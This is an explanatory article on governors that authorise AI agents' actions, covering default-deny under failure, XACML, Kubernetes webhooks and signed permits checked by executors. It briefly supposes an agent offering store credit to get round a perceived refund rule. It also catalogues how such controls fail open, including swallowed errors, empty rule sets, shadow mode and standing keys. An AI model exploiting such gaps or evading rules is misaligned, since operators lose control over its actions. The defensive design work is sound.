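# How an AI agent's governor should behave when it cannot answer: deny, defer and explicit permits under crash, timeout and network partition

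## What a governor does and how it can fail to answer

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that proposes actions with effects outside itself, such as sending an email, deploying software or paying out money. A governor is the component that decides whether a proposed action may run. The executor carries the action out, and can be a tool, a payment company's API (the interface through which other programs call it) or a wrapper around either. Operators put a governor between the agent and the executor because a model's output varies from run to run and nobody can verify the reasoning behind it before the action runs. They must also choose what happens to an action when no decision arrives.

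*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) gives a detailed design for a governor, including its behaviour under failure. The preprint describes Fatmi's own system, and the measurements are the developer's own, taken on a single workstation. Its definitions are still a good place to start, and several other designs from 2026 use similar ones.

### From proposal to execution

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her coffee grinder arrived broken, and the shop's support agent proposes to refund the $120 she paid. (The shop, its rules and its amounts are an invented illustration.)

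The proposal begins as model output, either a sentence or a structured tool call, and its format can vary between runs. The same refund may appear as "120" or "120.00", with the field labelled "order" or "order_id". Software therefore converts the proposal into a standard form before anything judges it. In Fatmi's design this form has seven fields, which for the refund would be: actor (the support agent's identity), target (the payment system), operation ("refund"), resource (the order number), parameters (the amount and currency), blast radius (how far the effects reach, here one customer) and context (the production environment). The conversion drops the model's own justification for the action, so a persuasive paragraph about an upset customer can't affect the decision.

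The software computes an action hash, a short fingerprint that fits that action only, from the standardised form. In Fatmi's worked trace, three versions of one email call differ in field order, a stray space and an empty metadata entry, but all three produce the same hash. A refund of $1,200 would produce a different hash from a refund of $120. The method depends on a good conversion to the standardised form. If the form has no field for something that matters, or the payment tool has side effects that its inputs do not show, the governor bases its decision on an incomplete description. Fatmi lists both problems among the design's limits.

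The governor then evaluates three inputs: the action A, the policy P (the shop's rules) and the state S (the facts the rules refer to, such as how much the agent has refunded today). Say the shop lets the agent refund up to $150 per order and $2,000 per day, requires a manager's approval beyond the daily total, and never refunds an order twice. If today's total stands at $900 and the order has had no refund, the answer is PERMIT: run it now. If the total stands at $1,950, the answer is DEFER: hold the refund until something changes, such as the arrival of a manager's approval. If the order has already had its refund, the answer is DENY: do not run it. Fatmi condenses the rule for execution into one line:

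Exec(A) ⇔ Eval(A, P, S) = PERMIT

The action runs if and only if the governor's evaluation returns PERMIT. The executor receives that decision as a permit, a signed record tied to the action hash, and pays the customer only after checking the permit.

Other designs share Faramesh's three-way answer. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for tool-using agents, sorts each proposed tool call into ALLOW, PROMPT or DENY. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) has Allow, Deny and Approve, where Approve suspends the action until an approval workflow finishes. It also has a runtime outcome called Failed, for when the duties that must accompany an action cannot be completed. The designs differ most over what a held action waits for. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) attaches a condition and a deadline to its Defer. The condition need not involve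 a person; it might be the completion of a security check on another machine. If the deadline passes first, the engine evaluates the action again. Fatmi's DEFER covers both human approval and other signals.

### Fail-secure, fail-open and fail-safe

Engineers who fit electric locks have long had to choose whether a lock stays locked or unlocks when the power fails. A fail-secure lock needs current to unlock, so it stays locked, while a fail-safe lock needs current to stay locked, so it unlocks.

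A governor is fail-secure if no action can run without permission when it fails. Many sources call this "fail-closed". A governor is fail-open if its failure lets actions run without permission. The lock trade often treats "fail-open" and "fail-safe" as synonyms, which is confusing here because "safe" implies an absence of harm, and letting actions run is not always harmless.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *fail secure* and *fail safe* separately in its glossary. Under its definitions, a system that fails secure stops in a way that preserves its secure state, though the failure may still damage some resource. A system that fails safe stops in a way that prevents damage to specified data, property and life, though the failure may still compromise security.

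Whether a lock should open or stay locked when it loses power depends on the door. A fail-safe lock on an exterior door admits anyone during a power failure, so whoever can cut the power can get in, according to iDigHardware's *faqs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022). A fail-open governor has the same weakness, because whoever can crash it can get any refund paid. On a stairwell door, letting people through matters more than keeping them out, since a locked door can trap people in a fire. From its 2024 edition onward, the International Building Code, a model code for building safety, requires fail-safe locks on stairwell doors to unlock on a power failure or a fire alarm, according to iDigHardware's *fail safe vs fail secure when and where* (2012, since updated).

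iDigHardware's *qq fail secure electrified hardware* (2023) explains that on most doors the choice affects only people coming in, because the inside handle works without power. This narrows the conflict, since the door can stay locked against intruders while everyone inside can still walk out.

For the $120 refund, the secure state and the harmless state are nearly the same, because a refusal only makes the customer wait. They differ for an agent that runs a cooling plant and proposes to start a backup pump as the temperature climbs, because refusing is secure but lets the equipment overheat. The plant's operator needs an equivalent of the inside handle, such as a thermostat wired directly to the pump, so that preventing the damage does not depend on the governor.

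### Four ways to get no decision

The caller, typically the agent's runtime or a wrapper around the executor, sends the proposal to the governor and waits for its answer. Four failures can leave the caller without a decision on the refund.

The governor may crash because of a bug, exhausted memory or a loss of power. The request may time out because the governor, though still working, answers after the caller's time limit. A network partition may block messages between the governor and the caller while both are still working. Or the governor may run normally but lack information it needs, such as the refund rules or the day's running total.

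Missing policy or state is the easiest of these to handle, because a working governor can report the problem. Fatmi advises implementers to make a missing input produce an explicit DENY, never a silent fallback. The caller can then act on that answer.

Crash, timeout and partition all look the same to the caller, which receives no reply. *Challenges with distributed systems*, an essay from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, breaks one exchange between two machines into eight steps, from posting the request, through the server's own work, to the client's handling of the reply. Any of these steps can fail. The refund request may get lost on its way to the governor, the governor may crash halfway through processing it, or the governor may decide PERMIT and the network may lose the reply. In all three cases the caller times out, and AWS labels the result UNKNOWN. If the other machine explicitly refuses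 the connection, however, the caller knows that its request never got through.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, studied systems with no limit on message delay, no synchronised clocks and no built-in way to detect a crash. In such a system, one process cannot tell whether another has stopped or is just very slow. They proved that under these assumptions no protocol can guarantee agreement among several processes if even one of them may stop without warning. Conditions on real networks are less severe than in this model, and real callers have clocks, but a clock only helps a caller guess whether a process has crashed. A crash is possible after two seconds of silence and likely after two minutes, but the answer may still arrive in the third minute. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, add that a sufficiently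 late response is as bad as none.

A governor that fails to answer is less dangerous than an executor that does. AWS illustrates the executor's case with a bank withdrawal that may or may not have gone through, where a careless retry could take the money twice. In Fatmi's design, the governor's evaluation has no side effects, so if a PERMIT is lost, the $120 stays where it was, provided the executor pays only when it has a permit.

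The caller does not know whether it faces a crash, a timeout or a partition, so it needs one rule for silence that covers all three. In a fail-secure system, that rule is to deny by default. It does not protect against a governor that answers wrongly, whether because of a bug, a badly written policy or an intruder.

### Where the governor runs

Fatmi lists four placements for a governor: inside the agent's process as a software library, in a separate process or container on the agent's host (a "sidecar"), as a proxy that all requests to tools must pass through, and as a hosted service that other parties reach over a network. Fatmi writes that the choice affects speed and fault tolerance but doesn't change what each decision means. That is true, but the choice also makes a good deal of difference to how often a caller gets no decision.

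AWS's essay offers a way to compare the four placements. Parts of a program on one machine share fate, meaning that if the processor burns out, they all stop and no code is left to handle the failure. Machines joined by a network do not share fate, so one can fail while another keeps running and has to respond. By this principle, the placements compare roughly as follows.

| Placement | Crash | Timeout | Partition between agent and governor | Missing policy or state |
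|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's process | Usually stops the agent too | A slow evaluation stalls the agent | None; the request is a function call | Exposed if rules or totals come from another machine |
| Beside the agent, same host | The agent can outlive the governor | Possible when the host is overloaded | Rare; messages stay on the host | Exposed if rules or totals come from another machine |
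| Proxy | The agent outlives the governor, but its route to the tools closes | Possible | Possible | Depends on the proxy's own data stores |
| Hosted service | Every agent that relies on it loses decisions at once | Possible, with longer network delays | Most exposed | Central rules, but still dependent on the service's data stores |

A governor that runs in the agent's own process can still depend on the network. Suppose the shop runs twenty support agents, each with a governor in its own process, under a shared daily limit of $2,000. Each governor needs to know how much the other nineteen agents have paid out. If the network fails, requests still reach each governor, but it cannot get the current total it needs to enforce the limit. Fatmi also requires all copies of the governor within one customer organisation to use the same version of the rules, and an isolated copy cannot confirm that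 its version is current.

The in-process placement is the fastest, but Fatmi notes that it also assumes the host has not been compromised, because an attacker who controls the agent's process controls the governor too. If the payment tool accepts requests only from the proxy, a crashed proxy blocks the refund without anyone applying a rule. That benefit disappears if the agent has a second route to the tool. Fatmi's text is not quite consistent about the proxy, since a later passage states that the governor does not relay the contents of requests, which a proxy does. One reading is that the proxy enforces decisions made by a governor elsewhere, in which case the link between them can fail as well.

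Fatmi's benchmark ran the governor as a single process on one laptop-class computer, with a local record of decisions. So it measured none of the network failures that the proxy and the hosted service are most exposed to.

### Safety and liveness

Two terms from the theory of concurrent programs, safety and liveness, describe what a governor should guarantee. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) describes a safety property as one where some "bad thing" never happens, and a liveness property as one where some "good thing" eventually happens. For a governor, safety means that nothing unauthorised runs, and liveness means that every request gets an answer.

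A safety property fails at an identifiable moment, such as when the shop pays an unauthorised refund at 10:02, and nothing afterwards can undo the failure. A liveness property never fails at any particular moment, because the missing answer might still come, so liveness alone is a weak guarantee for a waiting customer. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property under Alpern and Schneider's definition, because "every request gets an answer within two seconds" can fail at an identifiable moment. An operator can then watch for violations.

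Fatmi claims that Faramesh guarantees both safety and liveness. The safety guarantee is that an action does not execute if its evaluation returns anything other than PERMIT. The liveness guarantee is that every submitted action eventually yields one of the three decisions. A crashed process cannot issue a decision, so the liveness guarantee holds after a crash only if some component still running treats the missing decision as a DENY.

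That liveness guarantee has a larger gap, because any decision satisfies it. A governor that replied DENY to everything would answer every request and never let an unauthorised refund through, but the shop would never refund anybody. Gilbert and Lynch write of safety, "A quiet, uneventful room is perfectly safe." Similarly, the software newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property but never does anything good.

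Fischer and colleagues had to exclude a similar trick from their proof. Processes could always "agree" by choosing 0 regardless of their inputs, so their definition requires that both 0 and 1 be possible outcomes. A governor needs a similar but stronger condition, which is that every action the policy allows in the current state should eventually receive a PERMIT. The shop's governor then has to approve the $120 refund when the rules allow it, and a governor that refuses everything fails the condition.

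No design can promise this stronger liveness together with safety on an unreliable network. Gilbert and Lynch treat the conflict as a general fact about distributed systems. In the refund example, a caller that cannot reach the governor can either pay the customer without a decision, which gives up safety, or leave her unpaid until the outage ends, which gives up liveness. They write that engineers commonly guarantee correct behaviour whatever the network does and provide availability on a best-effort basis, an approach that suits systems whose parts can usually reach one another. A fail-secure governor follows the same approach. The shop pays no refund without permission, even during an outage, so the customer with the broken grinder may have to wait.

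## The default-deny rule

The execution rule lets the shop pay the $120 refund only after a PERMIT. Fatmi adds a rule for an evaluation that returns nothing:

Eval(A, P, S) = ⊥ ⇒ DENY

A crash, timeout, partition or missing policy can leave the result undefined (written ⊥), and the action then counts as denied.

The execution rule alone would stop the refund, because an undefined result is not PERMIT. The ⊥ rule labels that result DENY rather than DEFER or a separate error, and the label affects whether the agent gives up, retries or waits.

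The execution rule's "if and only if" protects the shop in only one direction, by forbidding an action from running without a PERMIT. A PERMIT can't guarantee that the action runs, since the payment company may also be down. Fatmi's appendix states only the protective direction and adds the order of events: if A executes, then a valid decision record for A exists, its decision is PERMIT, and it precedes the execution. A refund paid at 10:02 therefore needs a PERMIT from before 10:02, and a manager's approval at 10:05 does not repair the violation. If no valid record exists, the action is denied.

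### Origins in "fail-safe defaults"

The classic statement of the default-deny rule is in Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The paper lists eight design principles, on a page reproduced in Levchenko's university lecture slides, *Principles* (2017). One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is that a system should base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion, so that nobody has access until some condition grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965, but caution that many early ideas spread by word of mouth and are hard to attribute. The name conflicts with usage in the lock trade, which would call such a default "fail-secure".

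They give two reasons for it. In a large system, designers will overlook some objects, and an overlooked object is safer if nobody can reach it. Suppose the shop adds a tool for issuing store credit and forgets to write rules for it. Under default deny, the agents can't use the tool until somebody writes a rule, whereas default allow would let them issue unlimited credit from the first day.

Their other reason is that people notice wrongful refusals sooner than wrongful access. A faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to fail by refusing, which someone who can't do their work soon reports, whereas a faulty mechanism that excludes people tends to fail by allowing access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. This argument is weaker for AI agents, because an agent that is wrongly refused may try another tool, or tell the customer that a refund is impossible, without anyone reporting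 a fault to the operator. Refusal is still the safer mistake, but the operator has to count refusals to detect it.

Another principle on the same page, "complete mediation", requires a check on every access. Saltzer and Schroeder extend it beyond normal operation to initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. A governor is most likely to be unavailable at those times.

### The standard form in XACML

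XACML 3.0, an access-control standard from the industry body OASIS, divides the work between two components. A policy decision point evaluates requests, as a governor does. A policy enforcement point guards the resource and obtains a decision before granting access, as the caller's wrapper or the executor does.

The decision point can return four results: Permit, Deny, Indeterminate and NotApplicable. Indeterminate means that it could not evaluate the request, for example because of a missing attribute, a network error while fetching policies, a division by zero or a syntax error. NotApplicable means that it has no policy for the request. OASIS defines three kinds of enforcement point, which differ in how they treat Indeterminate and NotApplicable.

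| Result | Base | Deny-biased | Permit-biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Deny | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Indeterminate | Behaviour undefined | Refuse | Allow |
| NotApplicable | Behaviour undefined | Refuse | Allow |

The deny-biased column is the default-deny rule. Under this rule, the enforcement point may consult another decision point, or rewrite the request and resubmit it, as long as it refuses access in the meantime.

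XACML decisions can also carry obligations, duties such as writing a log entry. A deny-biased enforcement point allows access on a Permit only if it understands the obligations and will carry them out. A permit-biased one refuses access on a Deny only under the same condition. Read literally, the standard lets it ignore an explicit Deny that carries an obligation it cannot perform.

A product can therefore conform to XACML and still pay refunds when its decision point reports an error. OASIS's security notes state that an enforcement point must deny access unless it receives an explicit Permit, but the section they cite defines three kinds of enforcement point, and only the deny-biased kind has to do this. A buyer has to ask which kind a product implements. OASIS's later draft standard, ACAL, keeps XACML's four results.

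### Why the caller or the executor must apply the rule

A crashed governor returns none of the four results, not even Indeterminate, which requires a working decision point. The deny-biased rule requires refusal on "all other decisions", but a missing response is not a decision, so the programmer who writes the enforcement point must handle it separately. According to OASIS's security notes, an attacker who deletes messages may cause a denial of service but should not be able to cause an incorrect decision in a properly designed system. This supports treating a missing response as a refusal.

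The rule therefore has to be enforced by a component that keeps running when the governor stops. AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide*, the documentation for a gateway that authorises agents' tool calls, describes a client library in the agent's program that catches the network error and creates its own "deny", with a reason that mentions the error. The library also denies the call when the gateway returns any HTTP status other than 200. In both cases, the function that would have called the tool never starts.

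A denial made by the caller blocks only the calls that pass through the library. If the shop's agent can also run shell commands and holds a payment key, it can reach the payment company without the library. A check at the executor blocks these requests too, because the executor refuses any request without a permit, and a governor that is down issues none.

Fatmi's preprint is not entirely consistent on whether the executor must check for a permit. One passage requires executors to reject any request without a valid permit. The implementation notes describe the same check as an extra layer of defence, unnecessary for correctness if the system issues credentials only after a PERMIT and limits them to the authorised action. Under either arrangement, the agent cannot pay a customer until the governor issues a PERMIT. If the agent holds a standing payment key, neither arrangement is in place,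 and only the agent's own program enforces the default-deny rule.

### How a wrapper fails secure, and how one fails open by accident

The following wrapper, written in pseudocode, fails secure:

```
run(action):
    try:
        reply = governor.evaluate(action, time_limit)
    on any error or timeout:
        return refused(cause = OUTAGE)

    if reply is PERMIT:
        return executor.run(action, reply.permit)
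    if reply is DEFER:
        return held(reply.reference)
    if reply is DENY:
        return refused(cause = reply.cause)
    return refused(cause = OUTAGE)
```

The wrapper calls the executor only after an explicit PERMIT. The last line catches replies that the wrapper does not recognise, such as an empty message or a decision type from a newer version of the governor. The call to the executor sits outside the error handler because otherwise a network error after the payment had gone through would be returned as "refused", and the agent might pay the customer again.

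The next wrapper contains its own small governor and fails open, though nobody intended it to:

```
run(action):
    forbidden = false
    try:
        for rule in load_rules(action.type):
            if rule.forbids(action):
                forbidden = true
    on any error:
        write_log("could not check the rules")

    if not forbidden:
        executor.run(action)
```

The shop pays under any of three faults. If the rules fail to load, the error handler only writes a log line (a "swallowed exception"), and `forbidden` keeps its initial value. If a bad deployment has left the rule file empty, the loop runs zero times. If the agent proposes a "goodwill_refund", which has no rules, the list is empty again. An ordinary test may miss all three faults, because the wrapper behaves correctly whenever the rules load and cover the action.

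All three faults occur because the code assumes an action is allowed and searches for a reason to refuse it, which is the reliance on exclusion that Saltzer and Schroeder warned against. Refusing by default and searching for a rule that allows the action removes all three. The check must require that at least one rule allows the action and none forbids it. Requiring only that every rule approves the action is not enough, because that check passes when there are no rules, since any statement about all members of an empty set is true.

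AegisAgent's documentation describes the same three cases. Its gateway will not start if it cannot parse the policy file. It denies any action that matches no policy, and it denies calls to tools missing from its registry, including calls that disguise a tool's name with percent-encoding or changed capitalisation.

Software can spell the same name in many ways, and a rule that forbids one spelling may not match another. A web path, for example, can contain "/../" or replace a letter with its hexadecimal code. Many web servers treat NotApplicable as Permit, and OASIS warns that this is dangerous when the same address has several valid spellings. Converting an agent's actions to a standard form reduces the problem, but a list of known aliases can be incomplete. A spelling missing from the list causes an unnecessary refusal under default deny, but gives an attacker a way past the rule under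 default allow.

Some accidental permits originate inside the governor, where no wrapper can catch them. Suppose the shop writes its rule against double refunds as "permit the refund unless the refund history contains this order". If the history database is down and the lookup returns an empty list, the rule finds no earlier refund and the governor returns a well-formed PERMIT. XACML allows this by default, because a missing attribute produces an empty collection unless the policy's author sets MustBePresent, in which case it produces Indeterminate. OASIS recommends avoiding such negative rules where possible, and gives the example of a rule that grants access unless the person is a credit risk, which fails if the credit record is unavailable. Fatmi's advice to turn every missing input into an explicit DENY would prevent the second refund, provided the software can tell an empty history from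 a missing one.

A governor can also be working while nothing enforces its decisions. Fatmi lists a "shadow mode" that evaluates and records actions without enforcement, which is useful for testing new rules on live traffic. Fatmi claims that every mode preserves the same authorisation semantics, but in shadow mode an action runs even after a DENY, so the execution rule does not hold. If an operator forgets to switch the mode off, the system is fail-open and only logs the actions it should have stopped.

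Fallback routes are another risk when they reach the tool without passing through the governor. Fatmi classes communication protocols between agents and tools as fail-open because they respond to failure with a retry or an alternative path. That classification is too broad, since resending the same request to the governor grants no permission.

### The differing rules in Fatmi's preprint

The ⊥ rule leads to DENY, but other passages of the preprint allow DEFER as well.

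| Passage in Fatmi | Failure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the authorisation boundary (5.4) | Failure, timeout or missing context | DENY or DEFER |
| Safety guarantees (7.7) | Failure, missing policy or timeout | DENY |
| Governor failure (8.5) | Crash, timeout or partition | DENY |
| Network partition (8.5) | Lost connection between agent and governor | DENY or DEFER, by configuration |
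| Replicated governors (8.8) | No leader, or too few copies in contact to agree | DENY or DEFER |

A partition appears in two rows with different outcomes, although both rows come from the same short passage. The benchmark does not show which outcome applies, because Fatmi counts "deny/defer" as a single result when reporting that the prototype responded correctly in all 200 trials with a timeout or an emergency stop.

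All five passages forbid the action from running, so they don't conflict over safety. They differ over what becomes of an action that has not run. One phrase in the definition of the boundary helps to reconcile them: when evaluation fails, the "effective decision" is DENY or DEFER. That suggests separating the result of the evaluation from the outcome that the rest of the system acts on:

- If Eval(A, P, S) is defined, the effective decision is its result.
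- If it is undefined and a working component has safely stored the action for later evaluation, the effective decision may be DEFER.
- If it is undefined and no component has stored the action, the effective decision is DENY.

DENY is then the default, as in the safety guarantees, and DEFER is available only if the operator has configured it and some component can honour it. A lone governor that has crashed cannot hold a deferred request. In a partition, a component on the agent's side may still be able to, and so may the surviving copies of a replicated governor. This would explain why the preprint offers DEFER for those two failures and not for a crash. However, Fatmi does not state this condition, and the definition of the boundary allows DEFER for every kind of failure. An implementer who followed that definition could report a refund as "deferred" when no component has a record of it,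 and the customer would wait for a decision that nobody will make.

### Outage denials and policy denials

Suppose the governor is down at 10:00, so the shop's wrapper refuses the $120 refund. At 11:00 the governor is back, the rules are the same, nobody has refunded the order, and the day's total is still $900. The governor returns PERMIT. If the system had recorded the 10:00 refusal as an ordinary DENY, the same action under the same rules and state would have two different decisions.

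That would break one of Fatmi's central guarantees, that evaluation is deterministic and identical inputs always give identical decisions. Auditors rely on this when they re-evaluate old actions to check the log. An auditor who re-evaluated the 10:00 refund would get PERMIT where the log has DENY, and would suspect a fault or tampering. The solution is to treat the 10:00 refusal as an outage denial, where no decision could be obtained, distinct from a policy denial, where the rules forbid the action.

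The governor's own log can't be relied on to record denials made during an outage. Each of Fatmi's decision records includes a policy version and a fingerprint of the state, but a crashed governor writes no record, so the caller or the executor has to log these denials itself. The outage label must also be kept after recovery, because a governor that stored the denial as its final answer would keep refusing the refund.

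The agent needs the label to choose its next step. After a policy denial, it should stop or propose something different, because the same request will fail again until the rules or the state change. After an outage denial, the same request may succeed later. After a DEFER, the agent should wait, since the system already holds the action.

An agent can do harm by confusing an outage with a policy denial. If it takes an outage for a denial, it may tell the customer that she has no right to a refund, or offer store credit to get around the supposed rule. If it takes a denial for an outage, it may resubmit the forbidden refund every few seconds and add to the governor's load. Fatmi requires a fresh evaluation for each retry after an outage, because the rules or the state may have changed since the last attempt.

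Existing interfaces support the distinction poorly. The sample response in Fatmi's preprint has fields for the decision, a free-text explanation, the action hash and the time, but none for the cause of a denial. AegisAgent's client library also returns "deny" for an outage and leaves the details to the reason text. Its gateway returns 429 when a customer organisation exceeds its request limit, in which case the agent should retry later. It returns 409 when a request reuses a one-time number, and resending the identical request is then pointless. The library turns both into "deny" because neither status is 200, so an agent would have to extract the status number from the reason text to tell them apart.

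XACML handles this better by returning a status code with the decision. "Missing-attribute" means the caller may be able to supply what is missing and ask again. "Syntax-error" means the request or the policy needs correcting, so repeating the request won't help. "Processing-error" means the decision point has an internal problem, which may pass. The standard also forbids the decision point from reporting an attribute as missing once the caller has supplied it, so a caller that keeps adding missing attributes eventually gets a different answer.

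Explaining a denial in detail can help an attacker as well as an honest caller. OASIS permits a decision point to withhold the details of an internal error for security reasons, and advises naming missing attributes only when doing so reveals nothing sensitive. An agent needs only a single field that distinguishes "policy" from "outage" to decide whether to retry, and the full error can go to the operator's log. An attacker can still learn from that field when the governor is down, but can do little with the knowledge if every route to the executor fails secure.

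### Documented defaults

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across a cluster of machines, lets operators add outside checks on changes to the cluster. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes these checks, called admission webhooks, as HTTP callbacks that receive each admission request. An agent that deploys software to a cluster may have to pass these checks, so a webhook can serve as its governor.

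Each webhook has a failurePolicy setting for errors that the cluster does not recognise. Kubernetes's client reference lists its two values as Ignore and Fail, which correspond to XACML's permit-biased and deny-biased enforcement points. The setting also applies when a webhook times out, according to the client documentation in Debian's *V1ValidatingWebhook.md*. KEDA, a product that adjusts the number of running copies of a program to match demand, registers such webhooks. Its *Admission Webhooks* documentation for version 2.13 gives the default failurePolicy as Ignore.

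| System | What goes wrong | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes admission webhooks | Unrecognised error, or no answer within the time limit (1 to 30 seconds, 10 by default) | With Fail, the request fails; with Ignore, it proceeds without that check |
| KEDA's webhooks, version 2.13 | The admission controller is unavailable | The change proceeds without validation, unless the operator sets Fail |
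| AegisAgent | The gateway is unreachable or returns an error | The client library denies every protected tool call |
| AegisAgent | The gateway cannot parse its policy file | The gateway does not start, so the client library denies every call |
| AegisAgent | The queue for audit events is full | The gateway denies high-risk actions and any that change data, but evaluates low-risk reads as usual |

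The AegisAgent rows come from the project's own guide, which names the automated tests behind many of them. The guide's closing advice allows low-risk reads to continue when a component is unavailable, but under its detailed entries, reads also stop when the gateway or its database fails. Reads continue when the audit queue is full because the governor can still decide whether to allow each one.

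KEDA's default setting is to fail open, as its makers document, and skipping the validation of a scaling rule may do little damage. The same setting on a webhook that governs an agent's deployments would let any change through whenever the webhook was down. Each webhook has its own failurePolicy, so setting one to Fail doesn't change the others. An operator who relies on webhooks to restrain an agent has to check the setting on every one, including those installed with other software.

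## Permits: what the executor checks before it acts

Requiring a permit lets the executor apply the default-deny rule itself, even to requests that bypass the agent's wrapper. If the governor does not answer, the executor has no permit and does not act.

It would be dangerous for the executor to act whenever the governor is silent. Suppose the payment tool paid every refund unless the governor sent a stop message within two seconds. If that message were lost, the tool would pay a refund the governor had rejected. When the tool needs a permit to pay, a lost message can only stop a refund from being paid.

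The executor checks each permit's signature with the governor's public key, which it can store locally. It can therefore verify permits while the governor is down, but it can't create them, because only the governor holds the matching private key.

### What a permit contains

Fatmi describes the parts of a permit in several separate passages, which together give six fields.

| Field | For the $120 refund | Misuse it prevents |
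|---|---|---|
| Action hash | Fingerprint of this refund, including the order and the amount | Using the permit for another order, amount or tool |
| Policy version | The refund rules at the time of the decision | Paying under rules that the shop has since tightened |
| Digest of the state | Fingerprint of the facts the rules used, such as the order's refund history | Paying after those facts have changed |
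| Validity window | 10:00:00 to 10:01:00 | Saving the permit and using it next week |
| Single-use mark | A unique number that the executor records on use | Paying the same refund twice |
| Signature | Made with the governor's private key | Forging a permit or editing a genuine one |

The sample response in Fatmi's interface sketch includes only one item from this list, the action hash. If an implementer used that response as the permit, the executor would accept forgeries, and permits would never expire.

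Other designs from 2026 use similar records. In *ZeroGate*, Wang (2026) describes a signed pass that also names the agent and session that may present it. Wang works for Ond Holdings and ran the tests. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) defines an "effect permit" with a signature, an expiry time and a slot that allows one use.

The action hash addresses a fault that real products have had. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the product executed something the user's approval did not cover, although nothing had changed between approval and execution. One version of Cursor, for example, showed the user a command but not all of its arguments. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after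 a change that should have ended it. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the fault is across products.

In one OpenClaw case, the user approved the command "sh ./script.sh", and someone rewrote the script before it ran. A hash of the command's text would still have matched, so the hash has to cover the script's contents as well.

The state digest is the hardest field to get right. If it covers the shop's running total, every refund by any of the twenty agents changes the digest and invalidates every outstanding permit. Santos-Grueiro measured a similar effect when sixteen workers, each with authority for a record's current version, tried to update that record at once. One succeeded and fifteen failed, because the first write changed the version. In another test, checks limited to the facts relevant to each action allowed nine harmless cases that a service-wide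 counter blocked. For the refund, the digest should cover the order's refund history but not the daily total, which needs a different mechanism.

Wang points out that a permit's digest can match the executor's local copy of the state when both are out of date. The policy version can also match when it is out of date, because an executor that has lost contact with the governor can compare the permit only with the last version it received.

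### The executor's checks in order

The following pseudocode is for an executor that pays refunds. A refusal inside the transaction cancels the transaction.

```
execute(request, permit):
    if permit is missing:
        return refused("no permit")
    if signature on permit does not verify:
        return refused("forged or altered")
    if hash(standard_form(request)) != permit.action_hash:
        return refused("different action")

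    try:
        begin transaction and lock the records
            now = read_clock()
            if now < permit.start or now > permit.end:
                return refused("outside window")
            if permit.policy_version != latest_policy_version():
                return refused("old policy")
            if permit.state_digest != digest(state_for(request)):
                return refused("state changed")
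            if permit.number in revoked_permits:
                return refused("revoked")
            if permit.number in used_permits:
                return refused("already used")
            add permit.number to used_permits
        commit transaction
    on any error:
        return refused(cause = OUTAGE)

    return send_payment(request)
```

Suppose the $120 request arrives at 10:00:20 with its permit. The signature is valid, the hash matches, the time falls within the window, and the rules and the order's history have not changed. Nobody has revoked or used the permit. The executor records the permit's number and then sends the payment.

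If the agent presents the same permit with a request for $1,200, the signature still verifies because the permit is genuine, but the hash of the new request does not match the one in the permit. The executor refuses before it opens the transaction, so the permit remains unused and the shop can still pay the $120. If the agent edits the permit to contain the hash for $1,200, the signature check fails instead.

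The executor also rejects a refund smaller than the one permitted. In Wang's example, policy allows a refund of up to 60 units and the agent has a permit for 40. The agent can't use that permit to refund 30, because it covers one exact action, not a range.

The executor must compute the hash from the request it is about to send. If it accepted a hash from the agent, the agent could attach the hash of a $120 request to a $1,200 request. The request must also stay unchanged between the check and the payment.

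When the gate reads the clock also matters. Wang's gate, the component that checks passes, originally read the clock before it waited for the database lock, so it could accept a pass that had expired during the wait. Wang moved the reading to after the gate acquires the lock and repeated the experiments. In a test that holds the lock until a pass expires, the gate now denies the request.

The executor records the permit as used before it sends the payment, because a crash between sending and recording could lead to a second payment. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' actions, follows the same order, and a permit stays used even if the tool then fails. A refund that fails at the payment company therefore needs a new permit.

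### Why the executor has to check

Fatmi makes the executor's check optional in section 7.8 and mandatory in section 8.7, but both passages are labelled "non-normative", so neither settles whether the check is required. Section 8.11 has no such label and requires executors to validate the permit at the time of execution.

Narrowly limited credentials can replace the check only if the payment company enforces the limits. It has to reject the credential when the agent asks for $1,200, asks twice or asks too late. These are the same checks, applied to a credential instead of a permit. If the company's keys allow any refund, the agent can use the key it receives for its first approved refund to issue every later one, even after the governor crashes.

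In a fail-secure system, the executor must therefore check either a permit or an equally narrow credential before it acts. Fatmi's threat model assumes that executors obey the governor's decisions, but an executor that checks neither cannot obey them.

The check must also rely on something the agent can't produce. In Wang's experiment, the service that writes files checks a receipt from the gate, but the gate doesn't sign it, so anyone with the service's access credential could forge a matching receipt. Wang acknowledges this and describes the service as a research interface for trusted callers, unsuitable for public use.

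### Revocation and clock error

The shop may want to withdraw a permit, for example if a manager discovers that the order is fraudulent. Fatmi allows an operator or a policy update to revoke a permit, and requires that revocation block any later attempt to use it.

An executor that has lost its connection can meet this requirement only by refusing every permit, because it can't learn which ones the governor has revoked. Wang makes the same point about any isolated verifier, which can't tell whether a revocation has happened elsewhere. The verifier can accept the risk of acting on old information, refuse everything until the connection returns, or rely on a separate promise that limits what may change in the meantime.

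Suppose the governor issues a permit at 10:00:00, valid for 60 seconds. The executor loses its connection at 10:00:02, and the manager revokes the permit at 10:00:05. If the executor accepts permits while disconnected, this one stays usable until 10:01:00, 55 seconds after the revocation.

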